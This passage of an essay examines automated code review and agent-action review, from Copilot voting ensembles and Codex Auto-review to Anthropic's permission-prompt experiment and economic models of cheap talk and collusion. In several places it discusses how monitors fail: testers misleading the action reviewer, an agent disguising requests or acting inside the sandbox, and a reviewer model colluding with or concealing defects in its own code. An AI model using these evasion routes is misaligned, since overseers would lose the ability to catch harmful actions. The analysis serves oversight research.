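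In that example the lone finding was wrong. But a correct finding can also come from only one reviewer, and Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) points out that it can then fall below the threshold. Suppose there are three independent reviewers and a finding needs two votes. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing a bug, at least two will notice it about 65% of the time, slightly more often than a single reviewer would. If each has only a 20% chance of noticing a subtler bug, at least two will notice it about 10% of the time, half as often as a single reviewer would. At least one of the three will notice the subtler bug 49% of the time, but in most of those cases only one does, so the system discards the finding.

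Voting can still improve reviews on average if most bugs are the easier kind. GitHub compared an ensemble in Lite with its earlier single reviewer. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) reports that the ensemble's recall was 13.6% higher and that the share of its comments that seemed to prompt a code change was 8% higher. These averages don't show whether Lite became worse at finding subtle bugs.

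GitHub's other two levels use another model to combine the findings. This model can open files outside the change, so in GitHub's example it could find the code that prevents the crash and drop the false alarm. It can also keep a correct finding that only one reviewer made. GitHub made one of these levels, Balanced, the default in October 2026. The other, Max, is the most expensive level and also mixes models from different providers, because repeated runs of one model share its blind spots. In a benchmark with a budget of $3 per review, a mixture of two models caught 66.2% of known critical bugs, while the best single-model set-up caught 61.3%.

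The table gives GitHub's results for the three levels on real pull requests.

| Level | Reviewers | How Copilot combines findings | Precision | Recall | Findings per review | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four runs of one model | Vote | 69% | 57% | 1.24 | $0.19 |
| Balanced | Three runs of one model | Another model checks them | 75% | 61% | 1.14 | $1.18 |
| Max | Eight runs across three models | Another run of one of the models checks them | 73% | 67% | 2.01 | $7.90 |

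GitHub estimates recall by comparing Copilot's comments with problems that other agents or people found in the same change. Bugs that everybody missed are not counted, so true recall may be lower. The estimates also don't separate bugs that Copilot missed from bugs that it noticed but filtered out, so they cannot show how large the reporting gap is.

A more careful filter can produce a higher share of useful comments but fewer of them overall. Developers fixed 70.0% of the critical findings from Balanced, the more careful level, and 59.9% of those from Lite, but Lite posted more of them. Multiplying each level's fix rate by its rate of critical findings gives about 29 fixed critical findings per hundred reviews for Balanced and 35 for Lite. This is weak evidence that Lite is better at catching serious bugs, because the two levels may have reviewed different changes and a model classified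 which findings were critical.

According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, Anthropic's Claude Code team has several agents look for bugs and a separate group of agents vote on each finding. A bug that only one agent noticed can survive if the voting agents agree with it. This should help with subtle bugs, since confirming a problem is often easier than spotting it. The system posts only findings with enough votes and leaves out those that concern only style or tidiness.

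The software company Atlassian passes comments from its code reviewer, Rovo Dev, through two filters. A cheaper model first compares each comment with the code and removes those it classifies as factually wrong. A second model then removes comments unlikely to lead to a code change. Atlassian trained it on more than 50,000 of Rovo Dev's earlier comments, using records of whether developers had changed their code in response. Over a year and more than 1,900 repositories, 38.7% of the comments that Rovo Dev posted led to code changes, compared with 44.45% of comments by people.

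Each filter could also remove a comment about a real defect. The cheaper model may reject a correct comment because it cannot follow the reasoning of the stronger model that wrote it. The second filter learns from what developers did, including their mistakes. If they routinely ignored warnings about time zones, the filter would learn to withhold them, and the maintainer of the booking software would stop getting even the correct ones.

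### Filtering an agent's actions

The same kind of filtering applies when an AI system reviews an agent's actions rather than its code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. To do anything outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website, Codex used to need the user's permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate agent decides whether to give that permission.

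In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 took place within the sandbox, where no review was necessary. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Users therefore received three requests instead of the 720 they would have received under the old arrangement.

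OpenAI's case for this filter resembles the case for quiet code review. Frequent approval requests led some users to turn off the sandbox. A sizable minority inside the company had let Codex run any command starting with "python" without asking, which covers almost anything a program can do. Others approved commands without fully understanding them. Automated review of every request may well be safer than approval by a person who no longer reads them.

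The evidence for the filter's accuracy is mixed. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved, so it seldom blocks actions that users would allow. This is not strong evidence that those actions were safe, because OpenAI says that people sometimes approve commands they do not understand. On artificial tests, the reviewer denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection but only 90.3% of actions in which the agent had gone too far, for example by deleting something irreversibly.

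Trębacz and colleagues do not present the system as a guarantee of security. Their testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and an agent hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

With Auto-review, the user is also less involved in the decision than the maintainer in the clinic example, who got an incomplete list of findings but still had to approve the change herself. The reviewer decides, and the user hears about a denial only if Codex cannot find another way to proceed. OpenAI halts a run after repeated denials, which would stop an agent that keeps trying. But if the clinics' agent asked once to copy patient records to an outside server, was denied, and finished the conversion another way, the work would continue without interrupting the maintainer. She would probably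 want to know about the request before approving anything else the agent had written.

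## Why overseers read less than they are shown

If Codex had asked the maintainer for permission to copy the patient records, she might have granted it without reading the request. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how often people notice a dangerous request from a coding agent. Anthropic makes Claude Code, and wanted to know whether the classifier in its auto mode, which receives only part of the session, was at least as safe as asking the user each time. The company used the results to support making auto mode the default on its main subscription plans.

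### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

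The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Habit or tiredness probably explains much of the drop, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

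This is close to a pure attention gap. The command was short and on the screen, and professional testers could presumably have recognised the danger if they had read it. However, they had less to lose than a developer whose own database would be deleted, so they had a weaker reason to stop. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

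Anthropic's usage data suggest that people are inattentive outside the laboratory too. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands are probably safe. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans leave more room for disagreement than single commands do, but they also come up less often and matter more, so users may save their attention for them. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

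Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task, and because a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people check Claude's actions themselves when a change to live infrastructure could do great damage.

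### More changes for each reviewer

A permission prompt takes seconds to read, but a pull request can take an hour. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. They reached the target after ten months, and by then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

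The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The table converts these percentages into counts for every 100 pull requests at the start, assuming that the percentages and the growth figure cover roughly the same months.

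| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |

On these figures, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests, only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. This fits with He and colleagues' finding that the median reviewer continued to write about three reviews with comments a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. Reviewers seem to have kept reviewing carefully at about the old rate, and to have approved the extra changes quickly or not reviewed them at all.

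Reviewers may have read some pull requests carefully before approving them without comment. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so some of the missing human reviews reflect company policy rather than inattention.

The shortage of reviewer attention affected all the code, not just the AI-written code. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

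The effect on quality is uncertain. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet. The clinics' monthly report, for example, could put appointments on the wrong day for several months before anybody traced the error to the conversion.

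Other companies report similar pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines in the average human-submitted change rose by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If the two averages cover similar changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code for review. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. They also report that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and that some large groups have had thousands of reviews waiting. *Scaling Code Reviews* (Appajodu and Boyapati) reports that code volume at Salesforce rose by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. The 40-file conversion of the clinics' booking software would not be unusual there.

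Public projects may be moving the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* finds that over 50% of the agents' pull requests that projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the steady rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%. Maintainers may have become more cautious after early experience with agents. They also set their own pace, while the company that He and colleagues studied had a target to meet.

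That trend depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had started the agent. Independent review is less common for agents' work than for people's if that developer counts as the author, and more common otherwise. The same paper cites research by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Projects could be reviewing more of their agents' changes while each reviewer looks at them less closely.

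### What people do with the comments

Most AI code review comments get no reply. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Of the conversations started by an AI reviewer, 85% to 87% ended with the first comment, compared with about half of those in which people reviewed human-written code.

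Developers may read an AI reviewer's comment without replying, because they have little reason to tell a bot that they agree with it. For human-written code, about a quarter of the conversations that an AI reviewer opened led to a related code change with no further discussion.

Developers adopted 16.6% of the specific code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Because the AI reviewers made far more suggestions (88,011 compared with 25,673), both groups had about 14,500 adopted. The AI reviewers also made about 73,000 suggestions that developers did not adopt, compared with about 11,000 from people, and somebody had to read or ignore those.

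Zhong and colleagues count a suggestion as adopted only if the developer changes the line so that it is closer to the suggested code than to the original, and the project merges the change. They do not count cases where the developer reads the comment, agrees that there is a bug and fixes it another way.

A looser measure gives much higher rates. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 comments from three AI reviewers and counted how many of the threads somebody had marked as resolved on GitHub. The rate was 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. Marking a thread as resolved takes one click and does not require a code change, so these figures probably overstate how much developers used the comments, just as the 16.6% understates it. Atlassian's 38.7%, which counts comments that led to any code change, falls in between.

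### Poor findings or inattentive readers

Low adoption could mean that AI reviewers make bad suggestions or that developers ignore good ones. Judging by the reasons developers give, many suggestions are bad. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 AI suggestions that developers had discussed but not adopted. In 28.7% of cases the suggestion was wrong or would have broken the code, and in another 16.4% it was unnecessary or the code already dealt with the problem. About 45% of the sampled suggestions were therefore bad. In 24.0%, however, the developer fixed the problem differently, so the finding was useful even though the suggested code was not.

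We can learn little about inattention from this sample because it includes only suggestions that received a response, so somebody had read them all. Unanswered comments are much more common. In the data of Cynthia and colleagues, only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments (about 7%) had a reply. They examined 470 of the discussions and found that developers had accepted the comment in 114 (about a quarter) without marking the thread as resolved. In another 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional. Developers dismissed the comment as worthless in only 11. Developers who reply seem to take the comments seriously, but they may be unusual.

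Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, put more of the blame on the comments. They studied public pull requests, mostly by coding agents, and found that projects merged 45.2% of those with comments only from automated reviewers, compared with 68.4% of those with comments only from people. They then examined 98 pull requests that had only automated comments and were closed without merging. In 60.2% of these, no more than 30% of the comments contained keywords associated with important problems such as crashes, security holes or slow code.

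They conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to the failure of such pull requests, but their evidence is weak. They did not measure the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. Maintainers may also have ignored the unsuccessful pull requests for other reasons, in which case the lack of human comments resulted from their lack of interest. A security scanning bot had reviewed 36 of the 98 pull requests, so the result is only partly about language models.

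The comparison with human reviewers is not quite fair to AI reviewers either. A human reviewer can usually hold up a change until the author responds, which gives the author a reason to adopt even a doubtful suggestion, while most AI reviewers can only comment. AI comments are also harder to read. Zhong and colleagues measured an average readability score of about 43 out of 100 for them, against 67 to 73 for comments by people. A developer might skip a correct finding because it takes too long to understand.

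Presentation seems to matter, though perhaps not much. Cynthia and colleagues found that people acted on 75.5% of comments that included code ready to apply and 64.6% of those without it. They acted slightly less often on longer comments. Together, the features measured were poor predictors of which comments people would act on, so other factors must explain much of the difference, perhaps whether the finding was correct or how busy the developer was.

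Poor findings and inattention probably both contribute. False alarms also make developers pay less attention to later comments. Researchers would need to know in advance which comments were correct to separate the causes. Anthropic's experiment avoided this problem because every command it inserted was dangerous, so any approval was a mistake.

### Automation bias

The maintainer may also read less because she trusts the automated reviewer to have read for her. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a person to miss a problem because the aid did not report it (an omission error) or to follow the aid's wrong advice despite evidence against it (a commission error).

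*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports two kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. Participants without the computer monitored the systems better than those with it. Those with the computer missed events when it failed to alert them, and some followed its recommendations even when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it.

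The maintainer made something like an omission error when she approved the conversion after reading the two comments and seeing that the tests passed. She would have made a commission error if the reviewer had falsely reported that the reminder emails showed the wrong hour and she had told the agent to "fix" them, even though a test message in front of her showed the right time.

The testers in Anthropic's experiment also approved something they could have seen was wrong, which resembles a commission error. But every request came from an AI agent, so the experiment cannot show that they trusted the agent more than they would a colleague. They may instead have stopped reading prompts of any kind.

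Explanations may not protect people against commission errors, even though they give people something to check. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people solve problems with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. When the system explained its answers, people were more likely to accept them, whether the answers were right or wrong. The explanations did not improve the combined results of people and AI.

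Code review data don't settle whether explanations make people too trusting. Cynthia and colleagues found that people acted on 83.7% of AI comments without an explanation, compared with about 70% of those with one. But only 653 comments had no explanation, and most of those were about simple matters such as documentation or naming. Just 16 were about functional defects, where a mistake matters most. The figures also cover only whether people acted on comments, and judging whether they were too trusting would require knowing which comments were correct.

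The low adoption rates suggest that open-source developers do not blindly follow AI reviewers' suggestions, so commission errors may be the smaller danger there. Omission errors are harder to detect. A developer can ignore most of an AI reviewer's comments and still assume it would have flagged anything serious.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as AI review spread, possibly because people relied on the AI to find problems. But reviewers' workload also doubled over that period, and they might have cut back anyway. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving all reviewers the same defective change and the same amount of time, but telling only half of them that an AI reviewer had found nothing wrong.

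Overwork and reliance may also reinforce each other. He and colleagues cite automation research warning that people tend to over-rely on a system when they cannot keep up with what they supervise. The maintainer with nine other pull requests waiting is in that position. Her reliance may be sensible, since the better the automated reviewer is, the less likely she is to find anything by reading the code herself.

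## Economic models of authority without information

Aghion and Tirole's model shows when it makes sense for the maintainer to rely on the automated reviewer. In the general version, a principal, such as a chief executive, has the right to choose a project and hires an agent to investigate the options. Some projects would be very bad, and nobody can identify them without investigating. If the principal learns enough, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent learns enough, she accepts his recommendation, because a blind choice could be much worse. If neither does, she chooses no project.

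In code review, the overseer is the principal and the automated reviewer is the agent. Let E be the probability that the overseer is informed, and e the probability that the reviewer is. B is what the overseer's best option is worth to her, and the reviewer's preferred option gives her a share α of that on average. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she expects:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

The first term covers the cases in which she is informed, and the second covers those in which only the reviewer is. Suppose she understands one change in ten and the reviewer understands nine in ten, with α at 0.8 and B at 1. She expects 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.748. She has formal authority over every change, but in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) she approves the reviewer's choice without knowing whether she would have made it herself, so the reviewer in effect decides.

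### The return on reading

Suppose the overseer learns which option is best for her with probability E, and gains B if that option is chosen. When she doesn't learn it, she relies on the reviewer, which is informed with probability e and, when informed, chooses her best option with probability α. A small increase in E then gains her B(1 − eα) times that increase. If B = 1, e = 0.9 and α = 0.8, the return is 0.28, compared with 1 if there were no reviewer. Of the 0.28, 0.10 comes from cases in which the reviewer knows nothing and 0.18 from cases in which it is informed but its choice is not the best one for her.

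Aghion and Tirole assume that each further bit of effort costs more than the last. For example, if understanding a share E of changes costs the overseer 1.4E², she does best to understand 10% of them when she has the reviewer and about 36% when she doesn't. She is much better off with the reviewer even though she understands far fewer changes, because her payoff after subtracting the cost is 0.734 with it and 0.179 without it.

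An overseer who reads less after getting a good reviewer may therefore be making a sensible choice rather than showing automation bias. The model also predicts that people investigate less when they have less at stake, which may help explain the testers' inattention in Anthropic's experiment.

However, the overseer can choose the right amount of reading only if she knows e and α, and she has little chance to learn them from the comments she receives. If α is really 0.5, the return on her effort is 0.55, about twice what she thinks. At the same cost, she should understand about 20% of changes but will stop at 10%.

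A heavy workload also shifts real authority to the reviewer, because time the overseer spends on one change is not available for the others. Deadlines have a similar effect. In a version of the model where waiting means losing sales, the principal spends less time investigating the sooner the product will become obsolete, and may not investigate at all.

Aghion and Tirole nevertheless argue that some overload is good for an organisation, because subordinates have more reason to investigate when their boss is too busy to overrule them often. This benefit probably doesn't apply to an automated reviewer, whose effort depends on its instructions and computing budget rather than on the chance that its recommendations will be followed. An overloaded overseer would then lose control without getting more thorough reviews.

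In the model, an agent may also withhold information that would make the principal's own investigation easier, because once she is informed, she picks her favourite project instead of his. Her choice gives him a share β of his best payoff on average. If she leaves the choice to him, he gets the full payoff whenever he is informed, which has probability e. He therefore volunteers the information only if β is greater than e. An agent who is informed 90% of the time would share it only if her choices gave him more than 90% of his best payoff on average.

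An uninformed principal still has some power if the agent can produce evidence she can check. Aghion and Tirole give a case in which one project would harm her, and she refuses to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. The maintainer of the booking software could likewise refuse to merge the conversion until somebody gives her a test that runs the script twice. But she would first have to think of the danger of running it twice, which the reviewer never mentioned.

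### Reports the overseer cannot check

Often the overseer has only the reviewer's word. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much someone can learn from a better-informed adviser whose claims she cannot check and whose preferences differ from hers. *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, a tutorial on the model, gives the example of a financial adviser who always wants the client to invest more than is best for her.

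Suppose a defect's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The maintainer wants to put in an amount of work that matches the severity. The reviewer's target is always 0.1 higher, perhaps because its developers worry more about missed bugs than about wasted time. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the work the maintainer does and that side's target.

Exact reports are not credible under this disagreement. If the maintainer took them at face value, the reviewer would add 0.1 to each. She would learn to subtract 0.1, which would give the reviewer a reason to add more. But some vaguer reports are credible. In the most informative equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone), the reviewer uses two messages, "minor" for severities below 0.3 and "serious" for those above.

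The dividing line has to be at 0.3 so that the reviewer has no reason to send the wrong message on either side of it. If the reviewer reports "minor", the maintainer's best guess is the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3, so she does 0.15 of work. If it reports "serious", she does 0.65. For a defect of exactly 0.3, the reviewer prefers 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. It therefore prefers the response to "minor" for any milder defect and the response to "serious" for any worse one. If the line were at 0.5, the responses would be 0.25 and 0.75. For a defect of 0.45, the reviewer would prefer 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would report "serious" even though the defect was below the line.

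A third message is impossible at this level of bias. By the same reasoning, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Three ranges would therefore need a total width of more than 1.2, but the scale is only 1 wide. Three messages are possible only if the bias is below one-twelfth, and at a quarter or more the reviewer can convey nothing. If Cloudflare's reviewers had a bias of 0.1 and behaved like the adviser in this model, engineers could learn no more from their three severity labels than from two.

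There is always an equilibrium in which the overseer ignores the reports and the reviewer, knowing this, has no reason to make them informative. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides expect to do better in the equilibrium with the most messages. The overseer also does better in that equilibrium when the reviewer's preferences are closer to her own. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, without changing the result.

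The reviewer's less precise message is the one it has an incentive to overuse. "Serious" covers more than twice as wide a range as "minor", so a reviewer that tends to exaggerate is most informative when it calls a problem minor. If the reviewer instead prefers 0.1 less work than the maintainer does, as might be true of one designed to avoid bothering developers, the line between the two messages moves to 0.7 and "minor" becomes the less precise message. If that reviewer stays silent about problems below the line, a clean review covers everything from trivial problems to fairly serious ones.

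In this model, the maintainer can even do better by giving the decision to the reviewer. Her average squared error is about 0.083 with no report and 0.031 with two messages. If she commits in advance to doing exactly what the reviewer wants, the reviewer has no reason to be vague, and her error is the square of the bias, or 0.01. This works only if she is right about the bias. If it turned out to be 0.3, her error would be 0.09, and she would have done better to ignore the reviewer.

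In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser already has the information. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, lets the adviser choose what to learn, at a cost, and finds that the adviser then reports everything he learns, because he has no reason to acquire costly information that he would conceal. A reviewer like this would report everything it learned, but the overseer would still be missing whatever the reviewer had chosen not to examine.

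### A supervisor who sides with the author

Overseers are better off when they can check the reviewer's evidence. A reviewer might then withhold a failing test, but it could not easily invent one that also fails on the maintainer's computer. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of disclosing verifiable evidence to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Tirole used a similar assumption in a model with a third party.

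*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. In one example, the agent is a factory worker who makes parts, and the supervisor is an engineer who inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the principal pays the engineer a fixed salary and can observe all his dealings with the worker, the engineer has no reason to lie. The principal can then reward the worker as if she had inspected the parts herself.

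The arrangement fails if the worker and the engineer can make a secret deal. A report of faulty parts would cost the worker money, so he can offer the engineer something to conceal them. Tirole thinks the worker usually offers something other than money. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and that it was very hard to get information about the shops from them.

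In the 1985 paper, the engineer can also forge evidence. If the principal observes nothing else about quality, the engineer's reports become useless and the principal should not hire him. In Tirole's 1986 version, the supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it. Baliga, in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, notes that a supervisor is worth hiring in that case, and finds that one can be worth hiring even when nobody can verify his reports.

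When the supervisor can prove a defect, the principal can outbid the author's bribe to hide it. If hiding the defect is worth 50 to the author, he will pay the supervisor up to 50 to keep quiet, so the principal can offer slightly more than 50 for proof. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) consider an author who pays the supervisor to stop looking. The principal prevents this by widening the gap between her payments for a report with evidence and for an empty one.

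Collusion between the supervisor and the agent doesn't always cost the principal anything. In Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000), the supervisor monitors how hard the agent works, and the possibility of collusion adds no cost when the evidence is verifiable. In Tirole's 1986 model, as Baliga describes it, the supervisor instead learns about the agent's production costs. How much collusion could harm an overseer therefore depends on both what the reviewer checks and whether it can fake the results.

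In Tirole's model, a bribe matters because it gives the supervisor a stake in the agent's success. Training could give an AI reviewer a similar stake without a bribe. Suppose a company trains one model to both write and review code, and rewards it whenever a change gets merged. The model could learn that reporting defects in its own code lowers the reward. The maintainer cannot observe the rewards used in training, much as Tirole's principal cannot observe the bribes. This is one reason for OpenAI to watch for signs that its model is learning to evade its own reviews.

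Two copies of a model can miss the same defect even without a common interest. If both wrongly assume that the clinics' database handles repeated hours correctly, one may write faulty code and the other may approve it without detecting the fault. The reviewer has no evidence to conceal, so a larger reward for evidence would help only if it led the reviewer to test the assumption. A reviewer from another model family might reduce both concealment and shared mistakes, although models trained on similar material can also make the same mistakes.

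Tirole also argues that long relationships make secret deals easier to sustain, which would help explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Replacing one copy of a model with another does not create the same independence, because the new copy has the same training and may have the same stored notes about the project.

### A warning that nobody would act on

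Information can fail to reach the overseer even when she and the AI system want the same thing. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies a case in which the overseer knows how much she would mind various outcomes, and the AI system knows whether its proposed action is safe. The system can act at once, which gives her no chance to stop it, or ask first, in which case she can step in or trust it to go ahead. The paper treats this as a contextual bandit, a simplified decision problem in which actions do not affect later situations.

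In one of Tong's examples, a chief executive with no technical background supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes rewriting the login system to make it faster. While inspecting the code, it discovers that the rewrite would expose a timing fault and cause occasional login failures under heavy use. The executive could not have found this herself, and the agent does not know whether she cares more about reliability or speed.

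Tong values the rewrite at +430 if it is sound and −840 if it is faulty, for an executive who cares about reliability. She puts the chance of a fault at 30%, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and favours going ahead. A question from the agent subtracts 100 for lost time, which both of them want to avoid, while stepping in carries no extra penalty.

If she doesn't treat the agent's question as evidence of a fault, she will decide as she would have without it. The agent expects this, so it saves the 100 by not asking and makes the faulty change. Both are worse off by 840, although the agent knew about the fault and she would have stopped the change if she had known too.

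If they both understand that the agent asks only when it has found a fault, the question raises her estimate of the chance of a fault from 30% to 100%. She stops the change and they lose only the 100. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the kind of executive who would object, this arrangement gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal over never asking.

The avoidable harm occurs when two conditions hold. The executive must think a fault is unlikely enough to go ahead, which in this example means a probability of about 34% or less (430 ÷ 1,270). The agent must also think the probability that she would object is high enough to justify the cost of a question, which means more than about 12% (100 ÷ 840). Tong calls the region where both conditions hold a "slab", after its shape on a graph of the two probabilities. A credible question removes the slab because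 the executive's earlier estimate no longer affects what she does once she hears it. Her estimate affects only how often the agent will need to ask.

The agent's questions can be useful even if some are false alarms. With these payoffs, the executive should stop the change whenever more than about 34% of the agent's questions concern real faults. If the agent asks before every change, only 30% of its questions concern real faults, so she is right to approve every change. Claude Code's permission prompts similarly appear before so many harmless commands that a prompt by itself is weak evidence of danger. Codex's Auto-review leaves users with far fewer requests, which should make each one more informative. Tong recommends making questions scarce for this reason, but the paper is purely theoretical and did not test the idea on people.

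The executive may also learn from experience over many rounds. If rewrites keep causing login failures, she will eventually expect them, but the failures have to happen first. Tong shows that learning takes longer when good and bad changes produce similar visible results. For example, the clinics' faulty monthly report would look much like a correct one.

The agent can speed this up by asking even when it expects her to ignore the question. In Tong's version of the repeated game, she responds one round late, so the first faulty change still goes ahead, but after that she knows what a question means. Asking is better than never asking if future rounds matter enough to outweigh the initial loss. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, the agent must think there is at least a 13% chance that she would object, instead of 12%.

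Tong's agent knows for certain whether there is a fault and shares the executive's goals. The clinics' reviewer might have only a 20% suspicion about each withheld finding, so the maintainer would still have to make a judgement even after a credible warning. An agent with its own goals might also not ask, and in this game she could not stop it.

### Omissions that nobody chose

In these models, advisers and supervisors withhold information by choice. The adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model is vague because a more precise report would get him a worse result, and Tirole's supervisor hides evidence because somebody pays him to. An automated code reviewer may instead leave out a finding because Cloudflare's instructions exclude unlikely risks, because too few of GitHub's reviewers voted for it, or because the AI model analyzed the code incorrectly.

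Crawford and Sobel's result depends on the sender adjusting its messages to how the receiver interprets them. Suppose a reviewer adds 0.1 to every severity score because of a poorly worded prompt. The maintainer can subtract 0.1 and recover the exact severity, since the reviewer doesn't respond by adding more. A fixed reporting threshold is harder to correct for because she cannot recover the individual findings that fell below it, but she can check a sample of changes herself to estimate how many defects it usually hides.

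Aghion and Tirole's calculation depends less on strategy, because the overseer's return on reading is B(1 − eα) regardless of why the reviewer's choices differ from hers. However, the formula assumes that her chance of understanding a change is independent of the reviewer's. If she understands only the easy changes, which the reviewer also understands, reading gains her nothing when the reviewer is uninformed, and the return in the earlier example falls from 0.28 to at most 0.20.

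The assumption that preferences are stable is also doubtful for automated reviewers. People's interests usually change slowly, but a company can replace a reviewer's model, rewrite its instructions or raise its voting threshold in a day. The maintainer may spend months learning how much to trust the reviewer and then rely on that experience after the reviewer's behavior has changed. Even with the same model and instructions, two runs can produce different findings.

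Strategic behaviour could still arise without anybody intending it. Suppose a company trains a reviewer on whether developers act on its comments, as Atlassian did with one of its filters. If developers discount the reviewer's severity labels, versions of the reviewer that exaggerate severity may prompt more action and so score higher. Developers would then discount the labels further. Over several rounds of training, this could resemble the exchange between Crawford and Sobel's adviser and his client, even if no single review involved any calculation about the reader.

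A language model may also adjust a single review to the consequences it expects. One could test this by giving a reviewer the same defective change many times, with a note saying either that a critical finding will block the release or that the team will only record it. If the average severity rating is the same under both notes, the maintainer can measure the reviewer's bias and correct for it. If the average differs, a correction that works for recorded findings may fail for findings that can block a release.

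## Training AI systems on judgements made from a partial view

Such a test might reveal a bias that the reviewer acquired in training. Many AI systems learn partly from people's judgements of their work. If those people see only some of the work, training can favour behaviour that merely looks good to them.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two of a model's answers, or two records of what an agent did, and choose the better one. Another model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores new outputs. The developer then trains the original model to get higher scores. A common assumption is that if two options are worth G₁ and G₂ to the evaluator, she chooses option 1 with probability

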